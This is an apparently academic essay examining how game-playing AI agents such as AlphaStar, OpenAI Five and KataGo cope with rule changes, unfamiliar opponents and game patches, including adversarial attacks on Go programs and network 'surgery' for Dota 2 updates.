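An opponent who has just paid rent on Oriental Avenue is thus much less likely to pay again on Connecticut Avenue with the next roll. Kejriwal and Thomas argue that extra dice lower the expected income from a colour group for this reason. A simpler calculation supports their conclusion. The average roll is 7 with two dice and 10.5 with three, so a circuit of the 40 squares takes about four rolls instead of about six. Players therefore stop on fewer properties per circuit but still collect $200 each time.

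The railroads fare better with a third die. They are ten squares apart, and the chance of moving directly from one to the next rises from 3/36 (about 8%) with two dice to 27/216 (12.5%) with three. A good player would notice this and bid more for railroads. Adding one die, a seemingly minor change, alters the value of much of the board.

Outside Monopoly too, the visible size of a change can be a poor guide to its strategic effect. In CartPole, Boult and colleagues tested an agent that planned one step ahead using a fixed model of the physics. Moderate changes to gravity or to the strength of the cart's push made the model wrong but did not hurt the agent's performance. A steady sideways force did hurt it, because the force changed which way the agent ought to push. Boult and colleagues therefore measure novelty separately from "regret", how much worse an agent does than it would have done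 with the best available action. They call a novelty with almost no regret "managed".

### Unanticipated by whom?

Kejriwal and Thomas's claim about chess and Go concerns "unanticipated" novelty, and it matters whether the agent or its designers failed to anticipate it. For instance, a StarCraft patch that the publisher has announced surprises the agent but not its designers.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, distinguishes two abilities. "System-centric generalization" is the ability to handle situations the system has not encountered, and "developer-aware generalization" is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered. The first is easier to fake, because a developer can solve a problem and build the solution into the program. Chollet's example is ANALOGY, a 1960s program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence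 tests. Its author had worked out how to solve such puzzles and written the method into the code, so its success was better evidence of the author's intelligence than of the program's.

Kejriwal and Thomas use "novelty" in a sense close to the developer-aware one, since the teams that build agents for their simulator do not see the test changes beforehand. But those teams know that something will change and have a public set of example changes to practise on, so they can anticipate the general kind of change, though not the particular one.

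Balloch's word, "unanticipatable", is stronger still, since it suggests that nobody could have foreseen the change. The dissertation's own test changes meet that standard only for the agent, because a human designer could read the list of them in advance.

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. In his terms, a situation involves risk when people know how the outcomes are distributed over a group of similar cases, either by calculation or from past statistics. It involves uncertainty when they do not, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to any such group. A roll of the dice in Monopoly is a risk. So is the race that the next opponent on a StarCraft server will choose, because anyone can count past choices. Whether the next patch will let a unit tunnel under walls is uncertain, because no record of similar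 cases gives it a probability.

Not knowing how likely an outcome is differs from never having thought of it. The essay *‘We simply do not know’* quotes Keynes's examples of uncertainty, which include the price of copper twenty years ahead. People can imagine the possible prices without being able to say how likely each one is. In *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*, Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) are interested in outcomes that people have not even imagined. A gambler who knows only European roulette, which has a single zero, will not think of 00 when playing on an American wheel, which has both 0 and 00. Another gambler may know about both wheels but mistake the American wheel for a European one and so rule out 00. Both will be surprised if 00 comes up, but only the second could have prepared for it.

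In *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024), Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski want AI researchers to build games around this kind of ignorance. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence.) They define a game of Knightian uncertainty as one in which the effects of actions, the rewards, and the sets of available actions and observations can all "change abruptly at any point". In their main example, which resembles Ted Senator's, the rook suddenly moves like a bishop or a king, and what the agent had learned about the value of positions no longer applies.

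Their definition does not quite capture Knight's idea. Suppose a chess server switches at random moments between ten published sets of rules, each equally likely. This satisfies the definition because the game changes abruptly, but the player faces only risk because every probability is known. Samothrakis and colleagues add the missing condition that the agent does not know which games are possible. Because this depends on what the player knows, the same game can involve Knightian uncertainty for one player and not for another.

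### Training on many variants

A designer can try to prepare an agent for change by training it on many randomly varied games, a method called domain randomisation. Suppose a Monopoly agent trains on millions of games with one to six dice and random colours and rents. An experimenter then adds a third die to the ordinary game, and the agent plays well.

One can object that this agent has not coped with anything novel. It has played with three dice before, so the change resembles something in its experience and violates no assumption about the number of dice. In Chollet's terms, the developer foresaw the problem and dealt with it in training. Samothrakis and colleagues treat variations within reach of domain randomisation as the easier part of the test they propose. In that test, an agent trained on chess would first face chess variants with new pieces or board sizes, and later poker or backgammon.

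The reply is that preparing for many possibilities is a legitimate way to cope with change. Chadwick and colleagues point out that soldiers train on a vast range of "what if" scenarios so that few reasonable surprises will catch them unprepared. People who depend on a machine in a changing environment mainly want it to keep working, however it gained that ability. Balloch also observes that an agent with varied training tends to be less sensitive even to changes it never saw. Such an agent may not need to alter its policy. For example, a policy that takes in the history of a dice game can learn to infer the number of dice from the rolls and play accordingly.

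Both sides have a point, because they are asking different questions. Varied training is a good answer if the question is whether the agent will work in a world with three dice. But its success with three dice is weak evidence of how it would handle kinds of change the designer did not think to include. An experimenter could test this in stages. The agent might train with every number of dice from one to six except four, and then play with four, which lies between cases it knows. Seven dice would be slightly outside its training range. A game with no dice, in which players bid money for the right to move, would be outside anything the training program could generate. Good play in that last game would be much harder to attribute to the designer's foresight.

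Balloch warns that in complex settings, training varied enough to make adaptation unnecessary may take more data, time and computing power than are available. Boult and colleagues raise an objection of principle, that any list of possible changes, together with the worlds they produce, is itself a closed world. This applies to the experimenter's list as well as the designer's, but a test can still surprise an agent and its designer if it includes changes missing from the designer's list.

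AlphaStar's league training varied only the agent's opponents, so the agent practiced against surprising strategies but not with changed rules.

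## Unfamiliar opponents under unchanged rules

Premise 2 of the argument from AlphaStar's rating is that strong play in StarCraft shows an agent can handle the game's unpredictability. That unpredictability comes mostly from opponents, so the premise depends on how varied AlphaStar's opponents were and how well it played against people looking for its weaknesses. Go offers better evidence on weaknesses than StarCraft, because researchers have trained programs solely to beat a leading Go program.

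### Learning from human games

The 971,000 recorded games from which AlphaStar first learned all came from players in the top 22%. For each race, Vinyals and colleagues trained a network to predict a player's next action from everything that player had seen and done so far. The network also received a summary of the player's strategy, *z*. This listed the first 20 units and buildings in the order the player made them, along with the kinds of unit, building and upgrade that appeared during the game. The policy is therefore

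π_θ(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *z*)

which is the probability of choosing action *a*ₜ given the history *s*ₜ and the summary *z*, for a network with parameters θ. If *z* describes an early attack, the network imitates players who attacked early. In 10% of cases the researchers left *z* blank, so the network also learned to play without a prescribed strategy. After further training on 16,000 games won by very highly rated players, this imitator was already better than 84% of human players.

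Reinforcement learning came next. Trial and error alone tends to eliminate strategies that take a lot of skill to win with. If an agent that fights well with ground units builds a few aircraft and uses them clumsily, it loses more often, so training makes it less likely to build aircraft again. It would have to take thousands of correct steps by chance before aircraft helped it win.

Vinyals and colleagues used the human games to preserve such strategies. In some training games, the agent received a summary of a random human game and earned extra reward for following it. In others, it chose its own strategy. In both cases, training penalized it when its choices differed from those of the model trained to imitate humans. In a smaller experiment with one map and one race, an agent trained with all this human data reached an internal rating of 1,540, compared with 149 for an agent trained without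 any. A player that never acts scores 0 on this scale.

AlphaStar's range of strategies began with those human players already used. An early air attack might come unexpectedly in a particular match, but the designers had prepared the agent for it by choosing training data that contained such attacks.

### The league

StarCraft's strategies form cycles, so even an agent that knows many of them can keep cycling through them if it trains only against its latest copy. While learning to beat a cautious defence, it may forget how to stop an early attack. In the reduced experiment, Vinyals and colleagues tracked each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions. This averaged 46% with self-play alone and 71% when they mixed self-play with games against older versions.

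League training keeps old opponents available. The researchers periodically saved a frozen copy of each learning agent and added it to a pool. Twelve agents trained in parallel for 44 days, which produced almost 900 frozen players.

| Kind of agent | Number | Opponents | Purpose | Restarts from the imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Current main agents and the whole pool | To become the finished AlphaStar | Never |
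| Main exploiter | 3 | Main agents, current and past | To find weaknesses in the main agents | Each time a copy joins the pool |
| League exploiter | 6 | The whole pool | To find strategies that nobody in the pool can beat | One time in four when a copy joins the pool |

A main exploiter does not have to be a good all-round player. If it finds one trick that beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, a copy of it joins the pool, and the exploiter starts again from the imitator to look for another. A copy also joins if the exploiter runs out of time. The main agents then train against the copy and learn to beat it.

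Main agents spent 35% of their games on self-play and 50% on opponents from the whole pool. The remaining 15% went to past exploiters and to older main agents that they had forgotten how to beat. When an agent *A* needed an opponent from a set of candidates 𝒞, the training program picked player *B* with probability

*f*(P[*A* beats *B*]) / Σ_{*C* ∈ 𝒞} *f*(P[*A* beats *C*]), where *f*(*x*) = (1 − *x*)^*p*

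The exponent *p* determines how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. Suppose *p* is 2 and *A* beats three candidates 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. The values of *f* are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.8² = 0.64, which add up to 0.90. Dividing each by 0.90 gives the candidates' shares of the games, about 1%, 28% and 71%.

A beginner learns little from playing only opponents that easily beat it, so struggling agents used *f*(*x*) = *x*(1 − *x*) instead, which favours opponents of about equal strength.

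| Chance that *A* beats the opponent | Share of games with (1 − *x*)² | Share of games with *x*(1 − *x*) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 71% | 32% |

The program favours difficult opponents mainly because only a few players may have a winning trick. If it picked opponents evenly from 900 players, an exploiter with such a trick would appear in about one game in 900, and the main agent could keep losing to it with hardly any effect on its average result. With the weighting (1 − *x*)^*p*, the program keeps choosing the exploiter often until the main agent can counter the trick.

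Some evidence suggests that this worked. In the reduced experiment, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' internal rating from 1,540 to 1,824. In the full league, the main exploiters did worse as training went on, which suggests that weaknesses in the main agents became harder to find.

The league varied the opponent's strategy σ but not the rules *T*. Every exploiter started from an imitator of human play and had limited time to search, so the pool might never have included a strategy that was both far from human play and hard to discover.

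### Ninety games on Battle.net

For the final evaluation, Vinyals and colleagues entered AlphaStar on Battle.net, Blizzard's public server, which matched it with opponents. AlphaStar played anonymously, on maps it had trained on, against people who had agreed to take part in the experiment. A version from partway through training played 60 games with each race, and the finished version played another 30 with each. The finished version was rated 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg.

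A rating is a forecast of results against other rated players. For an agent rated *r* and an opponent rated *r*ᵢ,

P(win) ≈ Φ((*r* − *r*ᵢ) / 568)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The Terran agent, for example, should win about 83% of its games against players rated 5,500. To estimate each rating, the researchers looked for the value of *r* that best fitted the results, treating every game as independent of the others. This is reasonable if strangers play one game each, but it fails if an opponent can learn from a defeat and come back.

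The test made such learning difficult. The researchers stopped the midpoint evaluation while AlphaStar's rating was still rising because it had lost its anonymity after 50 games. In the final evaluation they spread the games over several accounts, partly to avoid recognition. They wanted to estimate AlphaStar's strength under "approximately stationary conditions", and acknowledge that these conditions "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play".

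AlphaStar's rating is therefore weak evidence about how it handles surprises. Suppose one player in a thousand knew a trick that always beat it. The finished version played 90 games, so its chance of meeting at least one such player would be 1 − 0.999^90, or about 9%. The rating would most likely be the same whether or not the trick existed, yet anyone who learned the trick could win every time.

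Vinyals and colleagues also tested the main agents against 17 "validation" agents, which they kept out of the league. Each of these followed a strategy that the researchers had picked by hand, such as an early attack with flying units or a "cannon rush", in which a player builds defensive cannons next to the enemy's base. The main agents did better against them as training progressed. (The caption to the chart of these results has it the wrong way round, with more and more validation agents beating the main agents, but this appears to be a slip.)

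This test is closer to what premise 2 requires, because the main agents had never played these opponents. But the strategies came from human data that AlphaStar had also learned from, and the validation agents learned in much the same way as the main agents. So the result shows that AlphaStar could handle new opponents that used known kinds of strategy.

### OpenAI Five's public Arena

Berner and colleagues opened OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 agent, to the public from 18 to 21 April 2019 to find out whether people could consistently exploit it with "creative or out-of-distribution play", meaning play outside the range of situations it met in training. They point out that beating the world champions once does not prove that an agent can cope with everything human players might try. OpenAI Five had trained against its current self in 80% of games and against older versions in 20%, with random variation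 in things like which heroes took part.

The agent lost 42 of the 7,257 games, and 29 of the 3,193 teams that took part beat it at least once. Its win rate was 99.4% with the 3,140 abandoned games counted as wins, and 99% without them.

The Arena was a better test of exploitation than AlphaStar's evaluation, because the players knew their opponent was an AI and could play it again. It was also much larger, with 3,193 teams. If one team in a thousand had known an unbeatable trick, the chance that at least one such team took part would have been about 96%. Twenty-nine teams won 42 games, so at least one team won more than once. Any repeat winners may have found something that worked repeatedly, or they may just have been very good at Dota 2.

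Still, the teams averaged only about two games, and none had more than four days to play. A weakness that takes months of practice to find could have gone unnoticed in the Arena.

### MaNa's win and some badly chosen armies

MaNa's win in the 2019 exhibition game is the best-known human victory over AlphaStar. In the match he had lost before it, DeepMind used a different agent from its league in each game, so a weakness he noticed in one game might have been absent from his next opponent.

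On DeepMind's internal leaderboard, the camera-using prototype that MaNa beat had a rating of over 7,000, almost as high as that of the version without a camera. Its loss to MaNa was thus hard to predict from its record against other agents. But one game is weak evidence, and the prototype had trained only briefly. The loss does not show that MaNa's strategy decided the game, or that the later Grandmaster version had the same weakness.

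Other examples come from Ma, Mi and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II*. They compared an agent of their own, which uses a language model to choose strategies, with recorded games in which AlphaStar played Zerg against skilled humans. In their view AlphaStar controls individual units extremely well but sometimes makes irrational strategic choices. They illustrate this with cases in which AlphaStar built things that were little use against the enemy's army:

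- Against a Terran army of soldiers and tanks, it built a large number of Corruptors, which are flying units meant mainly for fighting other aircraft.
- When a Protoss player attacked early with cannons and ground units, it built Spore Crawlers, which shoot only at aircraft.
- It had a strong economy but kept producing Roaches against a Protoss army that was well suited to killing them.
- Nearly 25 minutes into a game against Terran aircraft called Liberators, it was still relying on Queens, which were failing to stop them.

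In another game, AlphaStar had no Spore Crawlers ready when Protoss aircraft raided its base.

AlphaStar had seen ordinary units like these soldiers and tanks before, so unfamiliarity would not explain a failure to respond to them sensibly. It may have won many of its games through fast, precise fighting rather than by working out what the opponent was doing. That would weaken premise 2, because an agent that wins fights regardless of the opponent's plan has less need to deal with surprises.

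But Ma and colleagues chose these examples to make a rival system look good. A few screenshots cannot show how often AlphaStar made such mistakes, or whether they made it lose. The comparison is also uneven because the examples of the language-model agent's sensible choices come from games against StarCraft's built-in AI, while AlphaStar was playing skilled humans.

### How weak players beat a strong Go program

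The clearest evidence about unfamiliar play comes from Go. KataGo is a freely available Go program that learns by self-play and chooses moves by search, much as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs, called adversaries, solely to beat KataGo. In a game, an adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player. During training, however, it repeatedly played a frozen copy of KataGo, and its search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

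The first adversary exploited the way a game of Go ends. A game is over when both players pass, and under the scoring rules KataGo used, a player gets no points for territory that still contains enemy stones. Human players would usually agree that a few hopeless stones are dead and ignore them. The adversary left such stones in KataGo's territory, KataGo passed too soon, and the adversary then passed and won on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's.

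Wang and colleagues blocked this trick by preventing KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result. They then trained a second adversary, which gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small enemy group. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures all of it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

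This "cyclic" attack works less often the more KataGo searches. Search is usually measured in "visits" per move, roughly the number of continuations the program simulates. With no search, KataGo lost all 1,000 games. With 4,096 visits, which makes it much stronger than any human in ordinary play, it lost 97.3% of games. It still lost 82% of 50 games with a million visits and 72% of another 50 with ten million, when a single move can take over an hour on a good home computer.

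The adversary is bad enough at Go that even amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Wang and colleagues had some reason not to expect such a cycle, because earlier research had argued that these cycles become rarer among highly skilled players.

KataGo's model of the rules was correct, but it made errors in evaluating the positions where its search stopped. Self-play corrects such errors only for positions that arise in self-play, and large rings of stones rarely do. More search helps because it sometimes finds the capture in time, but it does not correct the evaluations.

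A person can carry out the cyclic attack without the adversary's unusual advantages, which were practising against a frozen copy of the program and consulting its network. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help, this researcher won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that head start would hardly ever lose to anyone. The attack also works on other programs. The adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without having trained on either, and human players have used the method against several more.

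People had used KataGo for about three years by then, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had already exploited these weaknesses. Many strong players can evidently use a system in the ordinary way without discovering a glaring weakness, so AlphaStar's 90 games provide very little evidence about whether it had one.

The attack has since become well known among professionals. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the champion Ke Jie, who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, explained on a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing as if they were stupid, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. Ke also said that this would certainly have beaten AlphaGo in 2017, but that is a guess, since nobody tested AlphaGo this way at the time. The nine-stone figure matches what Wang and colleagues found.

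### Defences and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it on positions it misjudged by starting 0.08% of its self-play games with a cyclic attack already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved KataGo, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the same attack.

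Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence in later versions of KataGo and added two of their own. First, they ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the current adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the improved KataGo. Second, they changed the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring patches, and some people suspected that this was why it misjudged large rings. They trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program reached roughly the level of the best human players when it used a lot of search.

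They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

| Defence | Visits per move by the defended program | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on cyclic positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same version, against a non-cyclic attack | 512 | 91% |
| Training on cyclic positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, final adversary from the same series | 65,536 | 42% |
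| The same program, against a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defence failed against at least one new adversary, though the defences made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the table won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the cyclic attack that differed in details a human defender would barely notice, such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it.

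The non-cyclic attack exploited a rule that forbids players from repeating an earlier board position. KataGo gave away two stones, apparently predicting that it could capture one back, but the rule made the recapture illegal. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network received an input that marked the forbidden moves. Training with a rule evidently does not guarantee that an agent will apply it in an unusual position.

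Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any one fixed attack, but each defence generalises poorly, so an attacker can find a variation that still works. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) mixed convolutional and transformer layers in one network. Using 24 games that Wang and colleagues published, they report that the probability of a successful attack fell from 70% with a purely convolutional network to 24% with the mixed one. This is a clear improvement against a known attack, but they did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, which is the test that the other defences failed.

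KataGo has changed since these studies, so the win rates in the table describe older networks, and the current ones may be harder to beat. Its developers were still training it to correct particular blind spots in 2025, according to KataGo's download page *Extra Networks*. Its official training had switched to transformers by September 2026, according to an update on the KataGo training site. The vision transformer result is a reason not to assume that the switch alone has solved the problem.

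### Whether a league would protect an agent

KataGo learned by self-play, while AlphaStar trained in a league that included exploiters, agents trained to find this sort of weakness. A defender of premise 2 could therefore argue that the attacks on KataGo reveal a flaw in self-play that AlphaStar's training had already addressed. Wang and colleagues, who attacked KataGo, name AlphaStar's league among the methods that may be more robust than self-play. Tseng and colleagues, who also attacked it, suspect that playing only against an equally strong opponent that chooses moves the same way discourages exploration.

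The nine rounds of attack and defence were a step in this direction, since each round trained an adversary and then taught KataGo to beat it. They did not make KataGo secure, but they used a single line of adversaries, each developed from the one before, and all of these ended up using cyclic attacks. AlphaStar's exploiters repeatedly restarted from a model that imitated varied human play, which should produce more varied attacks.

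More direct evidence comes from *Street Fighter*, a video game in which two characters fight hand to hand. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared agents trained against a fixed computer opponent with agents trained by two-player methods, including league training. Each agent then faced an exploiter, a new program trained to beat it. Agents trained by two-player methods were generally harder to exploit, but every agent, including those from league training, eventually lost more than half of its games to its exploiter.

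*Street Fighter* is a different game, and these leagues were not the same as AlphaStar's, which trained for 44 days on specialised hardware. But the result fits what happened in Go. Training against varied opponents reduces an agent's weaknesses, but a determined attacker can still find one. Vinyals and colleagues do not report training a new exploiter against the finished AlphaStar, so their results do not show how well AlphaStar would have resisted one.

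### What a high rating leaves open

The difference between AlphaStar's evaluation and the attacks on KataGo is the difference between an average and a worst case. Write *W*(π, σ) for the probability that an agent with policy π beats an opponent with strategy σ, and *w*(σ) for the share of opponents on a server who use σ. A rating mainly reflects

Σ_σ *w*(σ) · *W*(π, σ)

while an attacker looks for

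min over σ of *W*(π, σ)

An agent can have a very high average win rate and a very low minimum. With 4,096 visits, KataGo would beat practically any human who played normally, so its average is close to 1. Its minimum was at most 2.7%, because the cyclic adversary won 97.3% of games. A strategy that beats the agent barely lowers the average if *w*(σ) is tiny for that strategy.

Premise 2 is therefore true only in a limited sense. AlphaStar's rating is good evidence that it could handle the range of strategies that strong human players used when they did not know they were playing it. That is a real achievement, because much of the map is hidden and there are many possible strategies. But the rating is poor evidence that AlphaStar could handle a strategy designed to defeat it, or one that its league had never produced.

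A Go program far stronger than any human lost repeatedly to moves that an amateur could have answered, so fixed, fully visible rules do not protect an agent from unfamiliar play.

An agent can cope with a surprising opponent through robustness, which means continuing to play well without changing its policy, or through adaptation, which means learning from what went wrong. In its Battle.net games, AlphaStar could respond to what it had seen earlier in the same match, but its parameters stayed fixed. KataGo's parameters were also fixed while the adversaries played it, and it improved only when its developers trained it again.

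In July 2026 the top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap in Shin's favour. *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (羊城晚报, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, quotes Shin as saying that KataGo's third move in the first game was completely unexpected and made all the preparation useless. Shin lost that game badly. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that Shin won the next two games and so the match, which ended four days after the first game. Three games with a handicap cannot prove that Shin had adapted to KataGo's style, but a human player can use the days between games to work out an answer to a surprising move, whereas an agent with fixed parameters starts each game with the same policy, even after a loss.

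## New maps and game updates in StarCraft and Dota 2

Blizzard and Valve, which publish StarCraft II and Dota 2, continue to release patches that adjust units or add items, and Blizzard occasionally replaces some of the maps on its public server. Each update is a natural experiment on any agent that learned the earlier version. An agent that still wins after an update may have adapted by itself, or its engineers may have retrained it or kept it away from whatever changed, so the result is hard to interpret without knowing which happened.

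### AlphaStar's version numbers

The human games that AlphaStar imitated came from versions 4.8.2 to 4.8.6 of StarCraft II, and in its final test, on version 4.9.3, it reached Grandmaster level against human players. League training came between the two, and Vinyals and colleagues do not state in the main text or methods of their paper which version they used for it. If they used 4.9.3, the agent had 44 days of practice with the rules of the test. If they used one of the 4.8 versions, the agent first played under the new rules on Battle.net, and its rating is some evidence that it was robust to a patch.

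Even then, the evidence would be slight. Mathieu and colleagues thought the patch differences across versions 4.8.2 to 4.9.2 were small enough to ignore, and AlphaStar was tested on a version only slightly later.

AlphaStar might have trouble even perceiving a larger patch. Its inputs include each visible unit's type, position, health and weapon cooldown, but not its damage or range, which the network has to learn from experience. If a patch halved a tank's damage, AlphaStar's inputs would look normal at first, and the only sign of the change would be that the tank's targets survived longer than usual.

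One remedy would be to give the network the game's version as an extra input. Mathieu and colleagues point out that their data set records the version of every game. They already used players' ratings in a similar way. During training, the network received the rating of the human it was imitating, and when it played, they set this input to the highest value so that it would imitate the best players. A version number could likewise help an agent switch between sets of rules it had already seen. It would not help with a version released after training, because the network would not have trained on any games from that version.

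### Four maps out of seven

A few weeks before AlphaStar's final test, Blizzard changed the set of seven maps used for ranked games. Four of the old maps stayed: Cyber Forest, Kairos Junction, King's Cove and New Repugnancy. In a footnote, Vinyals and colleagues explain that "instead of retraining AlphaStar" they played on those four.

This was within the server's rules, since human players also have to select at least four maps. It is also roughly consistent with DeepMind's October announcement (2019) that AlphaStar played on "the same maps and conditions as human players". But the researchers adapted to the change themselves by avoiding the three new maps, so the natural experiment never took place. AlphaStar's rating is based on its play on four maps it already knew.

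The researchers could probably have tested AlphaStar on new maps without modifying the network. AlphaStar receives the map as a grid of 128 by 128 points, with the height of each point and whether units can walk or build there. A new map would fill the same grid with different values. How well AlphaStar would have played is unknown. It might have learned general lessons, such as to defend the top of a ramp, or it might have learned where the ramps are on particular maps. The footnote suggests that the researchers saw retraining as the normal way to prepare for new maps, but they report no results showing whether AlphaStar needed it.

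### How an update breaks a network

OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 agent, could not avoid updates in this way, because its engineers wanted to compare it with human professionals, who play the latest version. During the agent's ten months of training, Valve released versions with new items and abilities. The engineers also gave the agent more information, let it control more of the game and enlarged its network.

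Many of these changes would have broken the network if the engineers had left it alone. At each step it received about 16,000 numbers in a fixed order, and its parameters were suited to that order. An invented example with two inputs shows the problem. Suppose one unit in the network computes

*y* = 0.2 × health + 0.5 × damage

With a health of 10 and a damage of 4, *y* is 4. An update then adds a hero's armour to the game, and the software puts it between health and damage. The network still multiplies health by 0.2, but it now multiplies armour by 0.5, the weight meant for damage. Damage becomes the third input, which has no weight yet. If armour is 3 and the engineers give the third input a random weight of 0.9, *y* becomes 2 + 1.5 + 3.6 = 7.1. The rest of the network receives a badly wrong number, even though the hero's health and damage haven't changed.

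Berner and colleagues explain why more training is a poor way to fix this. New parameters start with random values, which add noise to the network and make it play badly. The training algorithm then makes large corrections that destroy skills the agent had already learned. The usual response is to retrain from scratch, but OpenAI Five needed months to reach a high level, and major changes came roughly every two weeks.

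### Keeping the old behaviour

The engineers developed a set of techniques they called surgery. These turn the old network into one that fits the new software and plays as well as before. Where the inputs and actions stay the same and only the network's internal structure changes, the condition is

π̂(*o*) = π(*o*) for every observation *o*

where π is the old policy and π̂ the new one. For every observation, the new network has to give each action the same probability as the old one did.

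This condition makes no sense when the inputs change, because the old network cannot read the new observations. Berner and colleagues therefore go one step back, to the state of the game itself. If *E* is the software that turns a game state *s* into the old inputs, and *Ê* the software that produces the new ones, the condition becomes

π̂(*Ê*(*s*)) = π(*E*(*s*)) for every game state *s*

When the engineers only added inputs, they could meet this requirement exactly. They kept each old weight with its input and set every new weight to zero. In the example, the weights become 0.2 for health, 0 for armour and 0.5 for damage, so *y* is 4 again. Armour has no effect on the output at first, but training can change this because the correction to a weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, and armour is not usually zero. If armour is useful for winning, its weight moves away from zero.

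Adding units inside the network takes slightly more care, because if all the weights into and out of the new units were zero, the units would be identical and training could not make them different. The engineers therefore gave the new units random incoming weights and set only the outgoing weights to zero. Each new unit then computes something different, but none of them affects the next layer until training changes its outgoing weights.

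Other changes allowed only an approximate solution. In August 2018 the engineers doubled the size of the network's memory, a layer that feeds its output back into itself at the next step, so they could not separate the new part from the old. They set the new weights to small random numbers, choosing the largest range that did not noticeably lower the agent's rating. They usually could not remove inputs without violating the condition, so they kept some obsolete ones and fixed them at constant values.

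Matching thousands of inputs to millions of weights by hand is slow. Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019), in *Neural Network Surgery with Sets*, describe a way to automate part of it. Their program names every input, traces which weights each one affects, and compares the results for the old and new networks. In a test on the network that played the world champions, they added 12 inputs for each hero, and the program carried over 98.68% of the parameters. This figure doesn't measure how well the network played afterwards. They write that deciding what to keep still "requires human labor and expertise".

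### When the game itself changes

Surgery preserves the old policy, which helps only if that policy still suits the game. A network that computes the same function after a patch will play the old strategy under the new rules, so any adaptation has to come from further training.

For some changes, including new versions of Dota 2, Berner and colleagues found it fairly safe to switch the training games to the new rules. The old policy "played well enough" in the new version to adapt smoothly. This is evidence that the agent had some robustness of its own, although they don't report win rates from before and after a switch. It also fits Langley's argument that most of what an agent knows stays true when part of its world changes.

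Where they could, the engineers introduced a change gradually, raising the share of training games played under the new conditions from 0% to 100%. They had learned to do this from "buyback", an action that lets a player pay to revive a dead hero immediately. A hand-written script originally controlled buyback, and when the engineers handed it to the network all at once, the network used it badly. So did its opponents, which were copies of it. The agent then began to adapt its whole strategy to games in which everyone misused buyback, and its general level of play fell. With a gradual introduction, the engineers could watch the agent's rating, and if it dropped, they went back and tried again more slowly.

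The appendix to Berner and colleagues' paper gives the dates when they moved training to new versions of Dota 2, along with the network's size.

| Date | Version | Main changes in the game | Parameters added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 August 2018 | 7.19 | New items and abilities | 122,802 |
| 20 December 2018 | 7.20 | New items, an extra item slot, a changed map | 28,860 |
| 5 April 2019 | 7.21 | New items and abilities | 6,824 |

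The last switch, to version 7.21d, came eight days before the match against the world champions. It increased the network's 158 million parameters by about 0.004%. The number of new parameters reflects how many new inputs and actions the engineers had to accommodate, but it is a poor measure of how much good play had changed. A different map, for instance, may require a new strategy without adding any inputs.

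OpenAI avoided one change instead. It announced in April 2019 that it had removed the hero Lich from the agent's pool because version 7.20 had significantly altered his abilities. This resembles DeepMind's choice of maps, and it means the agent's results after the update do not cover the changes to Lich.

### What surgery saved and what it cost

Berner and colleagues performed more than twenty successful surgeries in ten months, and many other attempts failed. To find out what the surgeries had saved, they trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch, using the final version of the game and the final network design throughout. They measured computing power in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for a day.

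| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 10 months | 2 months |
| Computing power (petaflop/s-days) | 770 | 150 |
| Changes to game or network during training | More than 20 surgeries | None |

Restarting training after each of twenty surgeries, at two months a time, would have taken 40 months instead of ten. The engineers admit that this comparison is naive, since in practice they would have made fewer changes. Rerun also benefited from what they had learned during the original project, so they could not have trained it at the beginning.

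Surgery did reduce playing strength. Rerun, which trained only on the final version of the game, went on to win over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, which had trained through every change and levelled off at a lower standard. Surgery may not be the whole reason, because the engineers had also experimented with OpenAI Five's training settings along the way, while Rerun followed a simpler plan.

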